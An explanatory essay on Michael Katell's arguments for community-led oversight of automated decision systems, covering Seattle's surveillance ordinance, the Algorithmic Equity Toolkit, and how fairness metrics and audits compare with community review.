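# Michael Katell on community-based oversight and technical fairness fixes

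## Michael Katell's work and the fairness metrics it questions

Michael Katell (1965–2024) was an American technology ethics researcher who studied the software that governments and companies use to make decisions about people. Working first in Seattle and later in London, he and various co-authors argued that better data and models cannot by themselves fix an unjust system. They believed the people subject to a system should help decide whether an authority uses it, and on what terms.

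In *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity*, Katell and colleagues (2020) warn that describing the harm as "algorithmic bias" makes more accurate data look like the remedy, and that people who describe it this way may never ask whether anyone should use the technology at all. Their aim, algorithmic equity, is for algorithmic systems to be accountable, transparent and fair, above all to the groups they have harmed.

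Two more terms recur in this work. An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or helps officials or firms make them. In *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, Katell, Dailey and colleagues (2019) count even an ordinary spreadsheet program if an office uses it for this purpose. In participatory design, a tool's intended users help decide what it is and does.

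### Career and publications

University of Washington Magazine's *Mike Katell, musician, community builder and AI ethicist, dies at 58* describes Katell as a guitarist and late-night radio DJ in 1990s Seattle who later ran the computer systems at Columbia Legal Services, a nonprofit law firm concerned with racial and economic justice. He spent ten years in IT there, according to Tech Policy Lab's *TPL alumnus Katell passes away in London* (2024), before starting a doctorate at the University of Washington's Information School under the philosopher Adam D. Moore.

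After finishing the PhD in 2020, Katell moved to London for a postdoctoral fellowship in ethics at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Katell was also a visiting senior lecturer at Queen Mary University of London and co-directed the Critical Platform Studies Group, a research collective that studies power in technology research. Katell's most frequent co-authors were Meg Young, a fellow doctoral student at the Information School, and P. M. Krafft, who worked at the University of Washington and then at Oxford.

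Katell died in London on 1 August 2024. Some online biographies still list the Turing fellowship as current. Queen Mary University of London and UNESCO have since set up a memorial fellowship in Katell's name. The university's page *Ms Elona Shatri* lists Shatri as the holder.

Nearly all of the writing is joint. The main papers from 2019 to 2022 are:

- *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (2019), with Young and Krafft, on Seattle's 2017 surveillance law and similar efforts in five other cities.
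- The 2019 toolkit paper, with Young, Krafft, Bernease Herman, Dharma Dailey, Aaron Tam, Vivian Guetler, Corinne Bintz and Daniella Raz, which presents materials to help activists question public technologies.
- *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), with Krafft, Young, Karen Huang and Ghislain Bugingo. They surveyed AI researchers and read policy documents, and found that researchers prefer to define AI by its technical function, while policymakers compare it with human thought and behaviour.
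- *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity* (2020), by the nine authors of the toolkit paper, on what they learned from making the toolkit.
- *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer for the Council of Europe, with David Leslie, Christopher Burr, Mhairi Aitken, Josh Cowls and Morgan Briggs.
- *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (2022), a proposal to a Council of Europe committee, with Leslie, Burr, Aitken, Briggs and Cami Rincón.
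- *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), a literature review with Leslie, Aitken, Jatinder Singh, Briggs, Rosamund Powell, Rincón, Thompson Chengeta, Abeba Birhane, Antonella Perini, Smera Jayadeva and Anjali Mazumder.
- *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), with Young and Krafft, on company influence over fairness research.

Katell's last projects were about equity in AI-supported medical technologies and the effects of generative AI on creative workers, according to *Mike Katell*, a biography from the medical writers' association EMWA. The research on creative workers came out after Katell's death as *Creative Industries and GenAI* (2025), with Katell first among fifteen authors. Katell was also writing a book with the working title "AI is Going to Destroy Us and Other Myths", according to CIM's *Dr. Mike Katell*.

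### What a fairness metric measures

Katell and co-authors questioned research in a field called algorithmic fairness. Computer scientists supplied many of the field's best-known tools, but Gosciak, Levy and Koenecke (2026), in *A Critical Pragmatism Approach for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe approaches ranging from formal mathematical definitions to broader ideas from other disciplines. The mathematical approaches include fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare how a system treats different groups, such as the ratio of their selection rates or the gap between their error rates.

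*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for civil servants that Katell wrote with twelve others, sets out the main fairness metrics. Some concern individuals. An employer might ask whether two applicants with similar qualifications got similar results, or whether an applicant would have got the same result if they had belonged to another group. But most of the public argument has been about group metrics, which compare rates across groups of people.

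An invented example shows how three group metrics work. An employer uses software to screen two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In the first group, 500 applicants would do the job well, compared with 200 in the second. The software selects 80% of the good candidates and 10% of the others in each group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Good candidates | 500 | 200 |
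| Good candidates selected | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Others selected | 50 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| All selected | 450 (45%) | 240 (24%) |
| Good candidates among those selected | 89% | 67% |

The software is fair by one common standard, "equalised odds", because the true positive rate (here, the share of good candidates selected) and the false positive rate (the share of the other candidates selected) are the same in both groups.

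"Demographic parity" requires groups to receive a benefit in equal or similar proportions. The software does badly on this metric, selecting 24% of the second group and 45% of the first, a ratio of 0.53. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rough test for such gaps, called the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, the difference generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The software would have to select at least 36% of the second group to pass. Failing the test does not settle a case, since an employer can still try to show that the procedure is related to the job.

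The software also fails "positive predictive value parity", which requires selections to be right equally often in each group. Among the people it selects, 89% of those in the first group are good candidates, compared with 67% of those in the second. A manager who learned this might start to trust selections from the second group less, even though the software's error rates are the same for both groups.

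Each metric reflects someone's legitimate interest. A good candidate wants the same chance of selection as a good candidate from the other group. The employer wants "selected" to mean the same thing for every applicant. A community that has long been shut out of these jobs may care most about how many of its members get one.

### Why the metrics conflict

The disagreement comes from the groups' different base rates, not from a software bug. The base rate is the share of good candidates in a group, which is 50% in one and 20% in the other.

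A group's selection rate, the share of its members that the software selects, is *b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*, where *b* is the group's base rate, *t* is the true positive rate and *f* is the false positive rate. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by (*t* − *f*). In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if *t* equals *f*, which would mean the software is no more likely to select a good candidate than a bad one.

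Predictive value is easiest to follow as odds. Because the software selects good candidates at eight times the rate of other applicants, the odds of being a good candidate are eight times higher among those selected than in their group as a whole. In the first group, the odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1, so 89% of those selected are good candidates. In the second, they rise from 1:4 to 2:1, or 67%. Of the people rejected, 18% in the first group would have done the job well, compared with 5% in the second.

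The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, recounts how in 2016 ProPublica reporters studied its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labeled "high risk". Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that the reporters had used the wrong measure, and that a "high risk" label meant a similar probability of reoffending for defendants of either race.

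ProPublica and Northpointe both described COMPAS correctly. ProPublica wanted equal error rates across groups, a standard researchers call separation. Northpointe relied on sufficiency, which requires that people who receive the same prediction have the predicted outcome at the same rate, whatever their group. COMPAS satisfied sufficiency but not separation, and the invented hiring software does the reverse. Computer scientists then proved that no system can satisfy both unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, and Green calls both exceptions exceedingly rare. Sufficiency is more widely used, partly because machine-learning models typically meet it without special effort.

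The proof takes the base rates as given. Green argues that the dilemma looks inescapable because researchers study the decision in isolation. To escape it, Green proposes reducing both the inequalities that people bring to the decision and the harm to those it goes against. In the hiring example, reducing prior inequalities could mean better training for the second group before anyone applies, which would narrow the gap between 500 and 200 and reduce the conflict between the metrics.

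### What a technical fairness fix changes

A technical fairness fix is a change to the data, model or threshold meant to improve a fairness metric. Before training, an engineer might give more weight to examples from a group underrepresented in the data. During training, the engineer might add a penalty that grows with the gap between groups. After training, the engineer can change the score an applicant needs.

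Suppose the employer chooses the last of these, to pass the four-fifths rule. Either of two changes would achieve this, but both would make the groups' error rates unequal. The employer could lower the required score for the second group until the software selects 360 of its members. Only 200 of them can be good candidates, so at least 160 are not, and the false positive rate rises to at least 20%, double that of the first group. The employer could instead raise the required score for the first group until the software selects only 300 people from it. The selection ratio is then 0.8, but at most 60% of that group's good candidates are selected, compared with 80% in the second.

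Separate cutoffs for different groups can also be unlawful. US discrimination law tries to stop employers from treating people differently because of race or sex, and to stop neutral-looking rules from falling more heavily on one group. Separate cutoffs might help with the second aim, but they conflict with the first, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids them in employment tests where the groups are defined by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Leslie and colleagues therefore tell project teams to check that their metric is lawful and to choose it for the particular use.

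Leslie and colleagues also point out practical limits of fairness metrics. An engineer cannot compare groups without data on who belongs to them, and such data are often missing or unreliable. Metrics for single characteristics are also poor at detecting when a system treats women and ethnic minorities acceptably on average but fails women from one minority. Leslie and colleagues stress that metrics do little to address the larger questions of how a team designs a system and what an organisation uses it for.

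If the employer replaced the software with a lottery that picked 30% of each group, the selection rates and both error rates would be equal across groups. The employer would have satisfied two of the three metrics with a procedure that cannot identify good candidates. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, suspects that some real hiring tools are not much better. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance.

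Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks the metrics are at best diagnostics. A large gap can alert people to discrimination, but closing the gap should never become the goal. Narayanan also points out that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still have been using it to help decide whom to jail before trial, based on crimes that the defendants had not committed and might never commit.

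## The case for community-led oversight, from the Seattle project

Community-led oversight means that the people exposed to a system, and the organisations that represent them, scrutinise it and have some influence over whether and how an authority uses it. Katell and co-authors based much of their case for it on work in Seattle, where a city law gives residents a say before the council approves surveillance technology. Katell, Young and Krafft first studied how city staff applied the law. They then worked with civil rights groups for a year on materials to help activists use it.

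### Seattle's surveillance ordinance

In 2013, Seattle became the first US city to pass a surveillance ordinance. It adopted a much stronger one in 2017, after a campaign by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington. *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2021) explains how the 2017 law works. The city publishes a "master list" of its surveillance technologies and prepares an impact report on each. A working group of community representatives evaluates how the technology affects race and social justice. Residents can comment, including at public events, and the City Council considers the report when it decides whether to approve the technology.

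The working group can record objections, but the council has the vote. The first reports covered licence plate readers and video cameras that the city's transport department used to manage traffic. According to Government Technology, a trade magazine, the working group and civil liberties organisations were concerned that nothing clearly restricted how the city could collect, use or store the data.

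In their 2019 study of the staff who carried out the ordinance, Young, Katell and Krafft found another gap. The staff did not regard any of their listed technologies as algorithmic, although several used machine learning, for example to read characters in images or recognise faces. Katell and colleagues recount in the 2019 toolkit paper that the staff saw these technologies as ways of collecting data, and so concentrated on privacy. A reviewer with that focus might ask how long the city keeps an image but not how often the software misreads it.

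A licence plate reader shows what such a review can miss. It looks like a camera, but its software also reads the characters on each plate and compares them with a list of plates the police are looking for. Some readers do not detect which state issued a plate, so they could confuse a driver from Arizona with one from Pennsylvania who has a similar plate number. Better software could fix this technical failure.

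Suppose the plate reader identifies the right car, and the plate is on the list because the owner has unpaid parking tickets. Katell and colleagues point out that unpaid tickets correlate with poverty, which in the United States is linked to race. Even a perfectly accurate plate reader would then flag poorer drivers more often, many of them from racial minorities. This is a social failure mode, an injustice that a system can cause while working as intended. Better character recognition would not fix it, because the injustice comes from what the city uses the list for.

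### How the team made the toolkit

The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit was at first meant mainly for officials. In January 2019 the researchers proposed a tool for identifying algorithmic systems, with a checklist of warning signs. The project plan, UW eScience Institute's *Developing an Algorithmic Equity Toolkit with Government, Advocates, and Community Partners*, names Katell as project lead and lists government employees and activists as intended users. The institute, a data science centre at the University of Washington, supplied student fellows for the summer.

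Three organisations became partners. The ACLU of Washington already led a coalition of local groups concerned with technology. Densho preserves the history of the incarceration of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and the Washington branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR-WA) defends the civil liberties of American Muslims.

The partners changed the project substantially. The researchers had planned to consult community members on panels near the end, but the partners asked to take part throughout. In June 2019 the team asked ACLU of Washington what its advocacy involved and what would help. It then made community organisers and activists its main audience instead of officials. Further meetings that month led the team to focus on the ordinance's public comment period, when residents can question a technology before the council votes.

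In July the partners asked for less technical material. Data scientists who read the drafts wanted full and correct explanations of concepts like clustering and classification, but this language easily overwhelmed community members. The team cut back its material on machine learning and asked more about how people use a system, such as whether its operators learn how accurate it is.

In August the team held three panels, one each with racial and social justice activists, immigrants' rights activists, and activists for formerly incarcerated people. It paid the panellists and asked them what was most and least useful in the drafts. In response, it shortened the materials so that people could use them in the field, and gave more space to the harm algorithms can do.

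These changes affected who the toolkit was for and what it contained, so they are good evidence that the partners had real influence. But the method is slow. After a year of design work, Krafft and colleagues still called the result incomplete and provisional, and they expected that reaching a shared understanding of algorithmic accountability with any one community would take many years.

### What the toolkit contains

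ACLU of Washington (2020) released the finished toolkit on 26 May 2020. Its four parts are short enough to print and take to a meeting.

The flowchart helps readers work out whether a technology is an automated decision system. Its questions include whether the technology responds to images or sounds, helps people make predictions or suggestions, and draws on other records. For a licence plate reader, the answer to all three is probably yes, because it takes in images, suggests which cars to stop and checks plates against a list. The strongest possible result is that a technology is "probably" such a system. Krafft and colleagues left this doubt on purpose, so that activists would look into borderline cases such as spreadsheets. They also avoided asking whether a machine can "see", because comparisons with human abilities encourage people to count only sophisticated, human-like technology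 as AI.

The system map shows how surveillance tools, databases and automated decision systems fit together, and who builds and runs them. It comes with definitions of the toolkit's main terms.

On the worksheet, activists fill in blanks about one technology, using information from the vendor, the government and other sources. They record the purpose each source gives for the system, then consider how someone could misuse it. The team wanted activists to separate these accounts because vendors often exaggerate what their products can do, and governments tend to focus on the results they hope for.

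The questionnaire is for use with officials, elected representatives and vendors. Some questions cover technical failure modes, such as "How are users of the system trained to recognize and resolve errors?" Others cover social ones, such as "Will the data be re-purposed from the original reason it was collected?" The questionnaire also asks for evidence of accuracy from someone other than the manufacturer, and for tests in the place where the city will use the system.

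The partners wanted difficult questions that an official could still answer. The researchers also decided not to use the toolkit to campaign for a particular policy, such as a ban on face recognition. They thought community groups should get the information and reach their own position. But the toolkit does present rejecting a system as a legitimate outcome. On the questionnaire's web page, ACLU of Washington says some systems may be so invasive or risky by design that they should be rejected for that reason alone.

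### The trouble with demonstrating inaccuracy

The team also built an interactive demonstration of face recognition, after the data science institute encouraged it to add a technical component that would suit the students' learning objectives. An early version compared photographs of ten celebrities with a database of 60 others. *Face Mis-ID* (Raz, Bintz and colleagues, 2021) describes the finished website. A user picks a public figure and moves a slider to set the match threshold, which is how similar two faces must be for the software to count them as the same person. With the threshold at 1.0, the software correctly matches Paris Hilton, who is white, but 28% of the results for the basketball player LeBron James, who is Black, are mismatches. The team chose the pictures by hand to illustrate earlier research on racial and gender disparities, so these figures are not new evidence of those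 disparities.

Katell and colleagues worried that the early version of the demonstration, by showing how often face recognition fails, could lead people to think the aim was to make the technology accurate. They thought a more complete demonstration would give more attention to the harm that fully accurate face recognition could do. Police with a perfect system could identify everyone at a protest or outside a clinic, and the system would be harder to avoid as it improved.

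The panels' reactions suggest the worry was reasonable. One panellist had always thought face recognition was "100% accurate". After using the demonstration, the panellist said it would be fine as a child's toy but not for making decisions about people. Most of the comments Raz and colleagues quote are about errors, and someone who objects only to errors might accept a system that made fewer of them. The team had planned to add case studies and quotations from people who were also concerned about accurate surveillance. The finished website also includes a question about whether even highly accurate face recognition has a useful role in society, given its use to watch communities of colour.

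### Three lessons and the idea of situated knowledge

In the 2020 paper, Katell and colleagues drew three lessons from making the toolkit, one of which was that many useful interventions are not technical. The questionnaire is an example. A resident can ask who corrects a system's mistakes, and judge the answer, without knowing how the model works.

They also found that community organisations benefit most from materials made for their own situation, even if these are hard to "scale" to other places. For example, the questionnaire barely covers data privacy and security because Seattle had already had policies on both for four years. Activists in a city without such policies would need different questions. This makes the approach expensive to spread, and the team could not find money even to translate the toolkit into other languages. Krafft and colleagues still hoped that activists elsewhere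 could use it, because it requires only that residents can question their representatives directly.

The remaining lesson was the warning about the phrase "algorithmic bias", a problem the team had run into in its own demonstration. The warning also explains why fairness metrics play such a small part in the toolkit. An activist can use a metric to show that a licence plate reader makes more mistakes with one group's plates, but not to decide whether police should be looking for people with unpaid parking tickets.

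These lessons draw on an idea from Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science. In the 1988 essay "Situated Knowledges", Haraway argued that all knowledge comes from people in particular bodies, places and historical circumstances, and that claiming to see everything from no particular position hides the position of the person making the claim. On this account, people can still be objective if they are open about where they stand and answer for what they claim to see, so not every opinion is equally good. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, also draws on Haraway to reject a sharp division between objective and subjective knowledge, and warns that discussions of AI ethics can leave out social knowledge.

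An engineer knows how often the licence plate reader misreads a plate, and a city employee knows how long the department keeps the images. Drivers whom police have stopped because of an alert know what happens next, including things no one has written down. If the council hears only from the engineer and the employee, it decides without what those drivers know.

That argument strongly supports consulting the people affected, but the council could listen carefully and still keep the whole decision to itself. Katell and co-authors need a second argument, about democracy, to show that residents should influence the outcome. In the 2019 paper, they argue that democratic government requires public bodies to answer to the public for the technologies they use to manage and control people. On this view, officials owe residents reasons for using a system, and residents may find those reasons inadequate.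 The 2020 paper also aims to return power to the people whom algorithmic systems harm most.

Community knowledge also has limits. Haraway warned against romanticising the views of less powerful people, who can be mistaken like anyone else. The team found that the organisers it worked with had varied, sometimes conflicting priorities, and it could not satisfy them all.

Katell and colleagues also raise a problem with public review. In the United States, wealthier residents have learned to use environmental reviews to delay or stop building projects they dislike, which has made affordable housing scarcer. People with time, money and lawyers could use technology reviews in the same way. Katell and colleagues suggest an independent review of both risks and benefits as one possible safeguard, but do not develop the idea.

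### How well the toolkit worked

The main test of the finished toolkit was a one-hour Zoom session that the ACLU of Washington ran for members of its coalition in June 2020. The researchers explained each tool in under a minute. Participants then tried the materials on a pretrial risk assessment, Clearview AI's face recognition app or a COVID-19 contact-tracing app, and described their thinking aloud.

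People with different levels of technical knowledge said the materials were accessible, and most said the questionnaire was very useful for their policy work. Some were surprised by how many technologies they recognised as automated decision systems with the flowchart. Two participants campaigning for state legislation said the toolkit would inform their work.

This is evidence that activists could understand the toolkit and liked it, but weak evidence of anything more. The participants belonged to a coalition that had helped make the toolkit, and they gave their opinions in front of its authors. Krafft and colleagues did not compare the participants with activists who lacked the toolkit, or check later whether anyone had used it to get an answer from an official or change a decision.

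### What the ordinance has achieved since

The ordinance has a longer record than the toolkit, and that record is mixed for supporters of community-led oversight. The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* lists five groups of impact reports, all of which the council approved, and contains no sign that the council has used the process to refuse a technology outright. A register of adopted reports would not show technologies that departments abandoned before a vote, or conditions they accepted to win approval. The city has also examined some technologies in use. In December 2020 the City Auditor's office published Sumitani's *Surveillance Usage Review* (2020), on the transport department's use of licence plate readers to measure travel times.

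The most serious test came in 2024, when Mayor Bruce Harrell's administration proposed a police pilot that combined video cameras, a gunshot detection system called ShotSpotter, and a "real-time crime center" to bring together camera feeds and other data. Hacks & Wonks' *Seattle Considers Controversial Surveillance Technologies with Flawed Approval Process* records that the city held a public comment period and that the Solidarity Budget campaign circulated a letter against the plan.

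Harrell soon dropped ShotSpotter. Sundberg (2024) reports in *Harrell Drops ShotSpotter from Surveillance Expansion, but Privacy Concerns Remain* that the mayor's office gave cost as the reason. The Urbanist, a local news site, suggested that a large public outcry and other cities' decisions to cancel their contracts might also have contributed. If so, public opposition helped stop one technology before it reached a vote. The council approved the cameras and the crime center that year, along with a large expansion of police licence plate readers.

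In August 2025, only months after the cameras began operating, Harrell proposed adding more. Sundberg (2025) reported that the plan would also give police access to hundreds of the transport department's traffic cameras. In all, the crime center would gain more than 365 cameras, according to Hacks & Wonks' *Seattle Moves Forward with Surveillance Expansion Despite Lack of Pilot Data*. The city had installed the traffic cameras to manage traffic, so giving police access to them was the kind of change the toolkit's question about re-purposed data was meant to reveal.

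The council passed the expansion in September. Axios' *How Seattle's surveillance could threaten its safe haven promises* (2025) reports that council member Alexis Mercedes Rinck voted against it, pointing out that the federal government had gained access to San Francisco's licence plate data, probably in breach of California law. The working group had raised a closely related concern during the first reviews about the lack of clear limits on how the city could use and store data.

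The city changed course in 2026 under a new mayor, Katie Wilson. In mid-March, shortly before a new state law on licence plate readers took effect, she halted their use as part of a wider review of the city's surveillance. The Urbanist reported that she also paused part of the camera expansion but kept the existing cameras running, except one with a view of a clinic that provides reproductive and gender-affirming care. In April, Axios' *Seattle pauses plate reader surveillance* (2026) reported that residents and more than a dozen community groups were asking the city to shut down its cameras and plate readers permanently.

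These events support Katell and co-authors' view of what people should ask about a system. The main worry in 2025 and 2026 was that federal agencies could use the data to find immigrants or people seeking medical care, and more accurate plate readers would have made that easier. The events give less support to the idea that the ordinance helps people act on the answers. The council approved the cameras and then enlarged the programme, and a new mayor ordered the halt when a state law was about to take effect. Community groups could use the ordinance to make their case in public, but it gave them no power to block a technology that the council wanted.

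## The case for technical fairness work, and where the two sides disagree

The best defence of technical fairness research starts with what community groups can learn from it. When police stop a driver because a plate reader misread a number, the driver knows about one mistake but cannot tell how often the software makes it, or whether it misreads plates from some neighbourhoods more than others. Someone has to collect many cases and count them to find out, and community groups need that work too.

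### What measurement can reveal

Some harms are invisible to each person they affect. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) cite a study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for first names common among African Americans were more likely to bring up adverts about arrest records. Someone who searched only for their own name could not have seen this pattern, which Sweeney found by comparing the results for many names.

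Gender Shades, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018, is the landmark audit of this kind. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. Each product was right about 90% of the time overall, but error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Microsoft and IBM soon reported that they had improved their software. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested the three products again, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group. The contrast suggests that the three companies improved their products because of the audit, and not simply because the field was progressing.

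The audit also helped people who wanted less face recognition. Abebe and colleagues say the research and advocacy that followed it led governments to question, limit or ban the technology in some settings. According to *Invisible No More* (2023), a report by the algorithm-auditing foundation Eticas, IBM stopped its research on face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling it to police forces. The companies announced these decisions in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audit was at most one cause among several.

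Measurement also gives courts and regulators something to enforce. An employer can dispute what "unfair hiring" means, but under the four-fifths rule an agency can ask for two groups' selection rates and divide one by the other. Narayanan lists cases in which outside pressure over discrimination led to changes. Facebook altered how it delivers adverts, Amazon scrapped a CV screener that was biased against women, and British police changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He thinks such successes are rare, and that none would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

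Building a model can expose choices that officials would otherwise leave vague. A judge can call a defendant "high risk" without saying what the risk is, but the designer of a pretrial tool has to pick an outcome to predict. Abebe and colleagues point out that such tools may predict whether a defendant will miss a court appointment, while the legal question at a bail hearing is whether the defendant will flee or commit violence. These outcomes differ, since a defendant may miss an appointment by forgetting it. Once the designer writes the choice down, a defence lawyer or community group can object to it.

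Abebe and colleagues also acknowledge the dangers. Some practitioners now treat the four-fifths rule as a target and overlook other discrimination. Even diagnosing a problem well may not get it fixed. The extent of homelessness in the United States is well known, but the political will to deal with it is lacking.

### Whether the harm is the error or the use

Katell and co-authors mainly object that searching for errors can distract people from a system's purpose. In an invented example, police use face recognition to scan 100,000 innocent people at a railway station, half from each of two groups. The software wrongly matches 0.1% of the first group and 0.5% of the second to someone on a watchlist. An engineer could equalise the rates by raising the first or lowering the second.

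| | First group wrongly flagged | Second group wrongly flagged | Total wrongly flagged | People scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 50 | 250 | 300 | 100,000 |
| Both rates at 0.1% | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Both rates at 0.5% | 250 | 250 | 500 | 100,000 |

Either change would close the gap, but the second would wrongly flag 200 more people. A competent engineer would choose the first, which spares 200 people, all from the group that the software had treated worse. If a false match can mean a night in a cell, that is a large benefit, and those 200 people have good reason to want it now, whatever the city later decides about surveillance.

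An opponent of the system can accept all of this and still want it gone, because the fix does not stop police from scanning 100,000 people whom they have no reason to suspect. Someone on the way to a political meeting may have more to fear from a correct match than from a false one.

These positions are compatible until the fix affects how much the police use the system. Suppose the city puts cameras in two more stations because of the improved figures, and police now scan 300,000 people. At an error rate of 0.1%, the software wrongly flags 300 of them, as many as before the fix, and three times as many people are under surveillance.

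This worry has a precedent in the history of insurance. Weinberg (2022) recounts in *Rethinking Fairness*, a survey of 58 critical works, how US civil rights and feminist activists challenged insurers for sorting people into risk classes. The industry responded by promoting "actuarial fairness" as a complex and apolitical technical matter. The argument then shifted from whether insurers should classify people by risk at all to whether their predictions were accurate.

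But Gender Shades is evidence on the other side, because it was a study of errors that helped the campaign to restrict the technology. Narayanan, who shares much of the critics' unease, says the common claim that small improvements hold back deeper reform is hard to test. Companies can clearly use a bias fix to change the subject, but it is much less clear that they usually succeed, or that leaving the errors in place would bring a ban closer.

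### Measurement as evidence for oversight

Katell and co-authors accept a role for measurement. In their toolkit, they advise activists to ask for independent accuracy tests, which somebody with technical training has to carry out. They object to relying on metrics alone, particularly when an organisation has already decided to use a system and wants a number to reassure people.

The two sides still disagree about who decides what to measure and what those people can do with the result. Narayanan's account of Retorio, a tool that scored job candidates from videos, shows why this matters. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate, or glasses to the candidate's face, the same video received a much higher score. A bias audit could easily miss this, because the scores might show no gap between men and women if bookshelves were equally common in their homes. An employer worried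 about discrimination law might pay only for the bias audit, while an applicant would want to know that a bookshelf could change the score.

Narayanan describes another harm that a bias audit would miss. Employers use these tools mainly on applicants for low-paid work, such as jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely on the psychologists and engineers who build them. A metric that compares applicants for the same job cannot show that only some kinds of worker have to perform for a machine.

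Technical work and community oversight depend on each other. The Retorio test, for example, was technical, and it gave people a reason to reject the product outright. But an audit commissioned by a vendor is a poor substitute for one based on questions from the people affected.

### What affected people find that specialists miss

Eticas has tried to combine the two approaches in what it calls community-led audits. Its *Latest News* page introduces a 2026 guide to the method, drawn from six cases in four countries over nearly a decade. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes a process in which the auditors and a community organisation choose a system together, agree on the questions, collect data and turn the findings into demands.

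How much community members can do depends on the audit method. They can try out a system under agreed conditions, or use their rights under European data protection law to request their own records and give them to the auditors. When auditors read source code or write scripts to query a website, members mostly advise and observe.

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, and its results influence parole. To audit it, Eticas worked with Irídia, a group that defends inmates' rights, which helped find people to interview and win their trust. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues found that inmates were the least aware that the system existed. Prison workers who supplied its information did not know how it worked and did not feel able to contradict it. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reports that people changed its results in fewer than 5%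 of cases. The interviews suggest that many staff deferred to the tool, although that figure alone could also mean that they agreed with it.

The audit also needed a statistician. Eticas had little official data, so it compared public figures on inmates and reoffending with the tool's risk factors, and concluded that RisCanvi was unreliable. This comparison is weaker evidence than the interviews because the public figures were proxies for the tool's own records.

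A separate technical audit in the Catalan justice department's repository, *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi*, found that the full version of the assessment produced more false positives for inmates who had committed property offences. No inmate could have discovered this from their own file, but error rates alone would not have shown that staff felt unable to overrule the tool.

Eticas also audited Azul, an online assistant from the insurer Zurich that uses a webcam image of a customer's face to estimate age, smoking status and body mass index, and then suggests a price for life insurance. Cedown Jerez, a Spanish organisation for people with Down syndrome, recruited 20 participants with the condition, and Eticas compared them with 20 people without it. Azul's age estimates were wrong by an average of 7.19 years for the participants with Down syndrome and 4.45 years for the others. Eticas'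 report misprints these figures as percentages.

Forty people are too few to support firm conclusions. Azul estimated that two women with Down syndrome, aged 23 and 24, were 5 and 8. Those two errors alone contribute 1.7 years to their group's average error. Customers can check Azul's estimates before they see a price. Eticas reported errors in the estimates but did not show that anyone with Down syndrome would pay more.

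This problem could also be found without a community-led audit. In the same year, *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2023) tested two other commercial tools on a set of photographs. Those tools were also less accurate for people with Down syndrome, and labelled some adults with the condition as children. Cedown Jerez's main contribution to the community-led audit was that people trusted it enough to take part.

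The clearest example of outsiders lacking necessary knowledge is an audit that was still unfinished in January 2025. Eticas wanted to know whether ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Bolt gave Roma neighbourhoods in Spain worse prices or service. To make the comparison, it first had to locate those neighbourhoods, but many Roma people live in informal settlements that official records do not show. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma communities for years, shared its own map data, without which even an expert statistician could not have made the comparison.

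These audits support a more modest claim than community advocates sometimes make. Affected people and their organisations know where to look and what happens after a system produces a result, and they can reach people who would not talk to a stranger. But they still need specialists to design comparisons and analyse the results.

### Local methods and systems sold everywhere

Katell and co-authors' approach is hard to scale. They spent a year making materials for activists in one city, while a vendor can sell the same face recognition software to hundreds of cities. If one laboratory finds that the software has a high false match rate for older women, every buyer can use the result, whereas hundreds of community groups working separately might never find the problem.

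Critics of technosolutionism, the habit of treating a social or political problem as one that technology can solve, explain why laboratory results are still not enough. Hendrix (2026) reports in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* that Ben Green ran into this problem while working with the city of Memphis on a data science fellowship just after college. Green's team built a model to predict which properties needed investment. The city could not maintain the software, which soon stopped working. It also lacked the money to repair or demolish the properties the model identified, so a more accurate prediction would have made little difference.

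In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) trace such failures to abstraction, a basic method of computer science. A programmer defines a component by its inputs and outputs and ignores everything else. A fairness researcher who applies this to a bail tool can study how defendants' records become scores and adjust the scores to satisfy a metric, but the model leaves out the judge who reads them. If one judge ignores high scores and another jails everyone who gets one, the same "fair" tool produces very different results.

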